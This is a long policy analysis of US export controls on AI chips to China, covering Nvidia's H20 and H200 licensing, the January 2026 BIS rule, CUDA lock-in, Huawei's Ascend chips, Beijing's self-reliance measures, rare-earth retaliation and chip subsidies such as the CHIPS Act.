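Chinese companies publish many of the most popular open models, which anyone can download and run, including DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. These models will run best on the chips their developers work on, so a bank in Brazil that downloads one has a reason to buy the same brand, whether Nvidia or Huawei. Nvidia (2026) warned investors in its August quarterly report that its exclusion from China's data-centre market had already helped competitors to build larger groups of developers and customers, and to challenge it worldwide. If so, a ban on sales to China also reduces American companies' sales in other countries.

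Officials also saw chip sales as a source of leverage. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. A country that depends on American chips has much more to lose in a dispute with Washington than one with its own supply.

Chinese AI companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. Their orders fund Huawei's next chip, and as demanding customers they find the faults in the current one. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a podcast interview that American export policy had "already largely backfired".

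The claim that sales to China fund American research is weaker. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, quoted in Fortune (2025), said that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy. In early 2025, China-only H20 chips brought in about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue. But the company's quarterly revenue has since grown from $44.1 billion to $115.8 billion with hardly any AI chip sales to China. In the quarter to July 2026, it spent about $7.1 billion on research and development and $19.7 billion on share buybacks, so the loss of Chinese sales is evidently not holding back its research. Supporters of sales could answer that the same money would matter far more to Huawei.

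### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

The dependence argument relies on software. AI developers usually describe a model in a general framework such as PyTorch instead of writing instructions for a chip directly. The framework calls on libraries of ready-made routines for multiplying grids of numbers or moving data between chips. Nvidia's libraries are part of CUDA, its programming framework, and work only with Nvidia chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues mention two of them: cuDNN, which supplies routines for neural networks, and Transformer Engine, which handles low-precision arithmetic in the kind of model behind chatbots.

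A company that switches to Huawei has to replace this layer with CANN, Huawei's equivalent. A simple PyTorch model may need few changes. A leading developer has much more work, because its engineers write their own routines to get extra speed from a particular chip and have to rewrite and retune them for a new one. DeepSeek wrote some of the code for training its V3 model in Nvidia's low-level instruction language, which Huawei chips cannot run. The engineers also have to relearn how to keep thousands of chips working together, and check that small differences in rounding do not spoil a training run. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for the training, which delayed the model's release.

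Much of this work has to be done only once, however. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it had optimised for Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, and other Chinese companies can reuse some of that work. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek gave early access to the model to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD, and Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud businesses were offering V4 within hours of its release.

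The lock-in is now probably stronger for training models than for running them. Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the 950PR, is mainly for running models, and the company planned to release a training version, the 950DT, at the end of the year. Huawei's CANN software reportedly has more than four million developers, still far fewer than Nvidia's CUDA.

### From the H20 ban to the H200

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed, so Nvidia could not get around it with a small redesign.

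The administration changed its mind three months later. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes intense lobbying by Huang, including meetings at the White House and in Beijing, before the government assured Nvidia in July that it could sell the H20 again. AMD received similar clearance for its MI308. In August the government announced that it would take 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. The arrangement was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids charging for licence applications.

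Few of the sales took place. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, the company said some Chinese customers had licences but it had shipped nothing under them. Kress thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if tensions eased. In the end the Chinese government restricted purchases, and Nvidia earned about $60 million under the licences. The American government's 15 per cent share would have been $9 million.

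On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. The table compares the chips, including the Blackwell B300, by memory and by total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of arithmetic speed.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory speed | US policy on sales to China |
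|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | Some licences granted from August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | Presumption of denial |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | Presumption of denial |

The H200 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20, but its memory is only 1.2 times as fast, so a Chinese buyer gains more in training models than in running them. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that the change of policy cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. These figures match the ratios of the B300's TPP to that of the H20 and the H200, respectively. The gap widened again in the quarter to October 2026, when Nvidia began production shipments of Rubin, which is about nine times as fast as the H200.

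### The January 2026 rule step by step

The rule that BIS published on 15 January 2026 set out a procedure for carrying out Trump's announcement. Nvidia would have to follow it to sell, for example, 50,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shenzhen.

The chip must first qualify. BIS requires a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is comfortably within both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS named, is only just within them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new chip for China to fit the limits.

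Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If Nvidia shipped the chips straight from Taiwan, or sent them to the Shenzhen company's data centre in Malaysia, BIS would apply a presumption of denial.

The volume cap limits the total computing power of H200s exported to China and Macau to half of what Nvidia has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If those customers had received a million H200s, Chinese buyers could receive a total of 500,000. A China-only chip like the H20 would have a cap of zero. But the cap applies to each product separately, so it does not limit the total number of American chips that China can buy.

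Nvidia must then certify that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, and will not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. Read literally, this is hard to promise, because the H200 needs scarce high-bandwidth memory and is made with the same family of TSMC processes as the Blackwell chips. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it was facing supply constraints.

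The customer checks are the longest part of the application. Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, and describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers. Because the Shenzhen company rents out computing power, Nvidia must also list the intended renters from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Unless BIS agrees, neither the cloud company nor its renters may pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application. This restriction is hard to reconcile with Chinese AI companies' practice of publishing open models, which makes the weights available to everyone.

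The laboratory that tests samples from each shipment must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time, which suspends the exporter's access to case-by-case review until the exporter finds another.

The testing requirement also exposes the chips to a tariff. TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import them into the United States for testing before it can export them to China. The day before BIS published the rule, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, exempting those going into American data centres. The government thus collects its share as an import duty, which the Constitution allows. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the cost on to customers, so the tariff reduces the profit that Chinese sales are supposed to contribute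 to American research.

When BIS explained the rule, it spoke of maintaining American leadership in AI but did not mention Huawei or Chinese dependence on CUDA. Most of the rule's conditions are meant to limit the harm from sales, and none requires buyers to keep using American technology.

### How many chips China took

The American government granted Nvidia its first H200 licence in February 2026, for small quantities, but months later Nvidia had still delivered nothing. According to Tom's Hardware, this was because American regulators required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

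Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) notes in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Kessler counted both Hong Kong and the mainland.

ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to an August Financial Times report summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland, but allowed them to send it to Hong Kong. This satisfies both governments' rules, because Hong Kong counts as China under American export law but has its own customs border. However, the city cannot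 power the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The 180,000 chips the two companies could still buy would draw about 230 megawatts, not counting cooling.

According to Nvidia's accounts, Chinese sales of its data-centre chips made up less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or under $890 million. The company had also taken a $0.4 billion charge for H200s and purchase commitments it no longer expected to need. In November it forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming none would come from AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

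The investment firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia had 66 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2024 and that its share could fall to about 8 per cent in the coming years. Huang said in 2026, before the first H200s arrived, that it had "dropped to zero". That figure describes new sales, and Chinese companies still run the Nvidia chips they bought earlier. They also rent chips abroad, which the November 2026 rule restricts, and use smuggled ones. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged to senators that smuggled chips exist. Some Chinese developers therefore still depend on CUDA even without new legal sales by Nvidia in China.

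### Can dependence form if Beijing resists it?

Lutnick's plan assumed that Chinese companies could buy what they liked. Most apparently wanted Nvidia chips, but their government restricted purchases of the H20 and then the H200. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. If Beijing can keep purchases at a level it considers safe, American sales will relieve shortages in China without creating much dependence.

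Supporters of sales can fairly reply that Beijing did let some H200s in, which suggests that Chinese companies' need for chips can outweigh their government's objections. They can also blame the poor results on Washington, which banned the H20, allowed it again and asked for a cut of the revenue, all within five months. Any buyer would look for a second supplier after that. Nvidia told investors that licensing itself encourages customers to seek alternatives, because licences can be temporary and come with burdensome conditions.

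A steadier policy would probably increase chip sales, but Washington would still gain leverage from Chinese dependence only if it might one day cut off the supply. Beijing has good reason to avoid dependence as long as it believes that threat. If Washington promised never to cut off the supply, Chinese buyers would be more willing to depend on Nvidia, but Washington would lose its leverage.

### Does a sale add more to China's capability or to American leverage?

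A chip adds to China's computing power as soon as a buyer switches it on, and it keeps working for years whatever Washington decides. Nvidia can refuse later orders, repairs and software support, but it cannot take the chip back, so the leverage from selling it depends on the buyer needing more chips.

Deliveries so far have been small. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received 20,000 H200s, equal to about 2 per cent of the AI compute that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates. The full 200,000 would equal about 20 per cent, a substantial gain for China, though OpenAI alone was using more than eight times as much. Huang's condition that Americans should always have more chips would still be met by a wide margin.

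Such sales hurt Huawei if they replace its own, but in 2026 they probably did not. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips that year, but Tom's Hardware reports that demand was likely to exceed that and had pushed up the price by about 20 per cent. When Huawei can sell everything it makes, an H200 sold to Tencent mostly adds to China's total supply of chips. The sale may still lower the price Huawei can charge, leaving it less money for its next chip.

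Supporters of sales expect two main benefits, leverage over China and less business for Huawei, but these are strongest at different times. As Huawei's output grows, Nvidia's sales would take more orders away from it. By then, however, Chinese companies would have an adequate domestic supplier, so they would need Nvidia less and Washington would have less leverage. Nvidia's CUDA software is the best reason to think the benefits could overlap, since a company may stay with familiar software for years after another chip has become good enough. DeepSeek's work on V4 suggests that China's leading developers will switch sooner.

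Some opponents reject this weighing of risks and benefits. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits for years by putting national security at risk, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. She said she had not met any American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI technology against the United States. Huang does not argue for military sales, and the January rule forbids them. Warren's objection is harder to answer when a permitted customer trains a model that the Chinese army later adopts. The rule requires cloud companies to keep military users away from models trained on the chips, but once a developer has published a model's weights, no licence condition can stop the army from downloading them.

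## The Chinese case for self-reliance

China's leaders wanted an independent chip industry years before the United States restricted AI chips, and Beijing now limits purchases from Nvidia for the same reason. They argue that a foreign government can cut off supplies at any time, that Washington uses its controls to contain China, and that China's future growth depends on chips.

### Why Beijing distrusts foreign suppliers

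In April 2016, when American companies could still sell China nearly any chip they made, President Xi Jinping told a conference on internet policy that dependence on others for core technology was the country's greatest hidden danger. He said that a company that relied on foreign components was building its house on someone else's foundations.

Two years later the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks and recovered only because President Trump agreed to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion fine. Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and in September 2020 TSMC had to stop making Huawei's chips. The H20 ban of April 2025, which Trump reversed three months later, gave Beijing more evidence that American supply was unreliable.

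The claim about containment is harder to settle. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". American officials reply that they restrict chips because chips have military uses. But Jake Sullivan's aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" is closer to Xi's description than a narrow military purpose would be. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, however, notes that the technologies Beijing favours reflect joint civilian and military priorities, which is what American officials fear. Each government can therefore cite the other's precautions as a reason for its own.

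The fullest recent statement of the Chinese case is the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's economic programme for 2026 to 2030, which the national legislature approved in March 2026. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the leadership warns that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" and calls for better preparation for worst-case scenarios. The plan lists integrated circuits first among the technologies that justify "unconventional measures". Sylvia Ma reported in *China sets 'technological self-reliance' as a key goal* that the Communist Party had not made technological self-reliance a major goal of a five-year plan for at least a decade.

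The planners also expect AI to drive growth across the economy. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists on Chinese policy, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one.

### From the 2014 chip fund to the new plan

By 2013 China was spending more on imported chips than on imported crude oil. The government issued a national strategy for the chip industry in June 2014 and set up an investment fund that September. In 2015 it launched Made in China 2025, an industrial programme with a widely cited target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in chips within ten years. Progress was slow. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 16 per cent of the chips the country used in 2020, and that Chinese-owned companies made only about 6 per cent.

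Chinese chipmakers needed customers as well as money. Chinese phone makers and cloud companies could buy better chips abroad, so they had little reason to take a risk on a domestic supplier. The American controls changed that from October 2022. Companies that would not otherwise have chosen a Chinese AI chip now had to consider one, and government support helped suppliers more once they had customers.

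The previous five-year plan predates those controls. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, finds that the new plan focuses much more on removing bottlenecks. It sets no headline target for chip output. It calls for progress in advanced manufacturing, equipment, materials, processors, memory and software together, since a shortage in any one can hold up the rest.

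### Equity funds, tax relief and loans

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The three rounds total almost $100 billion at the exchange rates of the time. The finance ministry, state banks and other public bodies supply the capital, and the fund's managers use it to buy minority stakes in companies such as SMIC and the memory maker Yangtze Memory.

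A chip plant costs billions of dollars and may lose money for years. Unlike a lender, a shareholder does not have to be repaid during that time, and the fund can later sell its shares and reinvest the proceeds. Local governments and commercial investors often invest in a company after the fund does, because its investment is a sign of Beijing's support.

Tax relief helps companies that already make a profit. Under rules from 2020, a manufacturer with a process of 28 nanometres or smaller pays no corporate income tax for up to ten years from its first profitable year. Since 2023 chip companies have also been able to deduct 220 yuan from taxable profit for every 100 yuan they spend on research. At the standard tax rate of 25 per cent, this saves them 55 yuan in tax, compared with 25 yuan if they could deduct only what they spent. The new plan promises a larger research deduction for companies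 in general.

A start-up without profits gains little from this and needs outside capital. Triolo reports that some large Chinese banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 per cent. Regulators have also let AI chip designers sell shares early. Moore Threads, a GPU company founded in 2020 by a former head of Nvidia's Chinese business, raised about 8 billion yuan in Shanghai in December 2025. Its share price rose more than fivefold on the first day of trading. MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX listed in Shanghai or Hong Kong within weeks.

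### Cheap power and state customers

Chinese AI chips generally use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that they needed 30 to 50 per cent more than the H20 to generate the same amount of text. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded by cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. At the full discount, a data centre whose chips use 40 per cent more electricity than the H20 would pay 30 per cent less for power than one doing the same work with H20s at the normal rate, although the grid would still have to supply the extra electricity.

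The government is also a large customer. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The government promises in its new five-year plan to buy more domestically developed technology and to improve its support for the first buyers of new equipment, who bear the risk that it will not work. It has also drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres in which 80 per cent of the chips would be Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026).

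### Purchasing guidance and customs checks

Chinese officials instructed private companies less formally. In July 2025, just after the US government agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a "back door" that would let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied this. Members of Congress had recently proposed that exported chips should report their location, which made it easier for China to raise the suspicion. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. According to the Financial Times, they were offended by Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

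In September the regulator reportedly told large internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Customs officers began inspecting chip shipments at major ports that autumn, first to enforce this guidance and then also to catch smuggled chips. In January 2026, according to Reuters, customs officers told customs agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Beijing can loosen informal guidance like this without repealing anything.

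The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, decides on purchases of Nvidia H200 chips case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In July 2026, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers to train models, but should give priority to Chinese chips for running them. This division makes sense for Beijing because Chinese chips are weakest at training, while running models gives Chinese suppliers a large and growing market.

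The limits are tight. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Their rated computing power would equal roughly 60 per cent of the AI compute that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. On the mainland, the price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product, so they plainly still want American chips.

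Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. But Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said in November that Nvidia had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Rare earths as a counter-lever

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics, and China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. It also dominates the production of gallium and germanium, which are used in some specialised chips, and in 2023 it began requiring licences to export them. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, China banned the sale of gallium and germanium to the United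 States.

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring exporters to apply case by case for licences to ship seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Deliveries slowed sharply, and some foreign car plants stopped work for lack of magnets. The United States retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software and other products, then lifted those restrictions in July as part of a deal to restore rare earth supplies. Lutnick said the renewed H20 sales were part of the same deal.

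Beijing went much further on 9 October, adding five more rare earths to its controls and claiming authority over goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of its value. Officials would have examined applications case by case if the material was for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for making the equipment used to produce them. The measure closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American tools.

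Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month and agreed on a truce, and China suspended the October controls for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licence requirements, which cover two metals needed for the best magnets, dysprosium and terbium, remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

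China also extended a separate suspension of its restrictions on critical mineral exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). It announced the extension on 24 November, a week after its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the American rule on remote access. The two presidents had met in between, and The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) presents the extension as an attempt to avoid escalation.

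A mineral embargo hurts quickly but gives every customer a reason to find another supplier. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in the American rare-earth producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. New refineries take years to build, but refining technology is far less demanding than ASML's. China's leverage may therefore fade sooner than America's, though China's new five-year plan commits the government to strengthening its advantage in rare earths.

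### The chip designers and their market shares

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese supplier. Cambricon, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, specialises in AI chips. Hygon makes both AI chips and conventional processors, the latter based on a design it licensed from AMD. T-Head belongs to Alibaba and Kunlunxin to the search company Baidu, so both began with a large customer in the family. Tom's Hardware published these shipment figures for 2025:

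| Company | AI chips shipped in China, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55.0% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20.3% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 6.6% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4.0% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 2.9% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 2.9% |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 2.1% |
| MetaX | 66,000 | 1.7% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 49,000 | 1.2% |

A weak chip counts the same as a strong one in these numbers, and other analysts get quite different results. Bernstein put Nvidia's share for 2025 at 40 per cent. The research firm TrendForce estimated that all foreign suppliers together had 34 per cent of the AI server market that year.

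Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that TrendForce forecast the foreign share would fall to 21 per cent in 2026. Chinese chip suppliers would have 56 per cent, and chips that internet companies design for themselves would make up the other 23 per cent. By August, TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take 90 per cent. Both forecasts came before Nvidia reported its $2.4 billion of Chinese sales, so the August one in particular may prove too high. Both also cover only new supply.

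### Huawei's Ascend roadmap

Huawei publishes the release dates of its Ascend chips years in advance, which lets customers plan around them. In September 2026 it moved the next generation forward, with the 960DT now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter. Huawei says the 960DT will perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice as many as its predecessor (Li Shuiqing, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*). The last column below converts these speeds into total processing performance (TPP). The figures for the 970 and 980 assume that Huawei doubles performance with each generation, as it has promised.

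| Chip | Huawei's date | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 series | 2026 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 960 series | 2027 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 8,000 | 64,000 |

On these figures, Huawei will match the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 in 2027 and pass that of the 2025 B300, which has a TPP of about 56,000, in 2029. Nvidia's Rubin already has a TPP of about 140,000. All the Ascend speeds and dates come from Huawei, and Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautions that some of the numbers have yet to be confirmed by a datasheet.

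Huawei is trying to make up for the gap by connecting more chips. Its "supernodes" join hundreds or thousands of them so closely that they share memory and work as one computer. The company says customers have installed more than 1,000 supernodes of its older 910C chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Huawei also claims that its networking lets a cluster of 100,000 chips run at 35 per cent of its rated speed instead of 20 per cent, which would mean that the same chips do 1.75 times as much work. But buyers still need to get enough chips, and Huawei admits that it cannot meet demand.

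### Waste and duplication

The sharpest complaints about wasted money have come from inside the Chinese government. In October 2020 a spokeswoman for the NDRC criticised companies that had rushed into chipmaking with no experience, technology or staff. One of them, Hongxin Semiconductor in Wuhan, had promised to invest 128 billion yuan and collapsed without producing a chip. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had run the Big Fund. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

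Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres with little regard for power supplies or demand. She cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that China's rate of cloud use is about 28 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States, because state-owned companies and government agencies have usually run their own computers instead of renting from a cloud company. The resulting small sites compete for the same scarce AI chips and use them less efficiently than a large cloud company would.

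The planners want to give the central government more say over where data centres go, move organisations onto large public clouds, and build a national network that sends work to idle machines. Schaefer thinks the state can help most here, because more intervention would do little to speed up chip engineering. The network will be hard to build because chips from different makers do not run the same code.

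Supporters of industrial policy can also point to solar power, where years of duplicated investment left China with factories able to make 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year. But Chinese chipmakers, unlike solar companies, cannot buy all the machines they need, and subsidising another factory would not get them ASML's best ones.

### The cost to AI developers

Self-reliance also burdens the companies that are supposed to keep China competitive in AI. DeepSeek and other leading developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Developers that turn to Huawei pay heavily, because Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT by 60 per cent, blaming a shortage of components. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 add to that shortage, and how soon Chinese factories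 can relieve it is disputed.

Beijing can reply that a developer who depends on Nvidia could lose its supply overnight, and that domestic chips will never improve without demanding customers. Some evidence supports the second claim. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Their combined rated speed equals that of about 80,000 H100s, which makes this a large order by Chinese standards. But the price of an H200 on the mainland suggests that many companies would rather buy from Nvidia and risk being cut off.

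*首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了* (Huang Xinyi, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that developers have trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend chips. Huawei also says that 61 per cent of the developers working with its CANN software are now from outside the company. The total is small, at about 5,200 active developers a month. Some reports put it at four million, possibly by confusing CANN with Kunpeng, Huawei's line of conventional processors, for which the company claims 4.16 million developers.

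## The case for making chips at home with public money

The United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and India have all launched or enlarged chip subsidies since 2021. Like China, they want a chip supply that no foreign crisis can cut off, and they worry most about a crisis in Taiwan.

### Why governments pay

TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims and has threatened to take by force. A war or blockade could stop production of nearly every leading AI chip, and replacing the lost plants would take years. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion.

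Chip buyers have little reason to insure against a war over Taiwan on their own. A company that paid extra for chips made elsewhere would lose business to rivals that kept buying from Taiwan, and most of the damage from a war would fall on other people. Supporters of subsidies conclude that governments should cover the extra cost.

Supporters of subsidies also point out that other governments already subsidise chipmaking. The American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 per cent in 1990 to 10 per cent in 2022. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Summary of Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing Report* (2020) estimated that building and running a plant for ten years cost about 30 per cent more in America than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and attributed 40 to 70 per cent of that gap to government incentives. The association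 was lobbying for subsidies at the time, and some later estimates of the gap are much lower.

The third argument is that public money can build a skilled workforce, and Taiwan is the best evidence for it. In 1976 its government licensed chip technology from the American company RCA and had engineers at a state institute learn to use it. In 1987 it put up nearly half of TSMC's starting capital. The McKinsey Global Institute finds that Taiwanese chip workers are now about 30 per cent more productive per hour than those in mainland China and that know-how spreads as people move between chipmakers and their suppliers. A country without such a workforce cannot hire one in an emergency. TSMC delayed its first Arizona plant by a year because it could not find enough people who could install its equipment.

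### How each kind of support affects the decision to build

A company choosing between Texas and Taiwan compares what a plant would cost in each place with what it could earn there. A grant reduces how much the company has to invest. Officials choose which companies get grants and usually pay in stages as the work progresses, which gives them some control but takes time. Samsung and TSMC both postponed American plants while they waited for grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Strict conditions can also deter companies. Demand for chips swings too sharply for a company to promise to fill a plant by a certain date, as Thornton, Hadland and colleagues explain in *Attracting Chips Investment* (2024), a report for the industry association.

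A tax credit is more predictable. At 35 per cent, it returns $35 of every $100 a company spends on qualifying buildings and equipment, without the company having to persuade an official that the project deserves it. The American credit also has a direct-payment option, described in BDO's *Section 48D Credit Opportunities for Semiconductor Manufacturing and Production Equipment Companies*, so a company that owes little tax can still benefit. However, the government pays the same credit for a plant the company would have built anyway.

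Many Asian governments have preferred to exempt chipmakers from profit tax. Thornton and colleagues expect these exemptions to become less effective because large multinationals now face a global minimum tax of 15 per cent. Some companies are asking for bigger equipment grants instead.

A cheap loan helps a company that is short of cash but makes little difference to one as profitable as TSMC. When a government buys shares from a company, the company gets money it does not have to repay, but its existing owners give up part of their future profits. The purchase may keep a struggling manufacturer in business without making any particular plant a better investment.

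Tariffs make imported chips more expensive, which strengthens the case for a domestic plant at no cost to the treasury. Chip buyers pay instead, and they cannot avoid the tariff until there are enough domestic plants. This is a problem for a government that also wants cheap computing power for its AI companies, which is presumably why the American tariff of January 2026 exempts chips for domestic data centres.

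### The CHIPS Act and the stake in Intel

The CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022. It provided $39 billion for plants and $11 billion for research, along with a 25 per cent investment tax credit that Congress raised to 35 per cent in 2025. The credit covers plants whose construction begins before the end of 2026.

By July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to *Semiconductors* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The department had paid out $13.1 billion by April, including $7.9 billion to Intel. The other companies combined had received only about $5.2 billion, nearly four years after the law passed.

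Intel got its money early because the Trump administration rewrote its contract. The original award depended on construction and production milestones at six projects. In August 2025 the government removed the remaining milestones and took 9.9 per cent of Intel's shares in return for $8.9 billion, which included $3.2 billion from a separate defence programme. Under the new contract, the projects count as complete once Intel has spent as much as its award on eligible costs. The department found that Intel had already done this, so it counts all six as complete, although Intel has delayed the opening of its Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030 and said in 2025 that it might cancel the plant if it could not find more customers.

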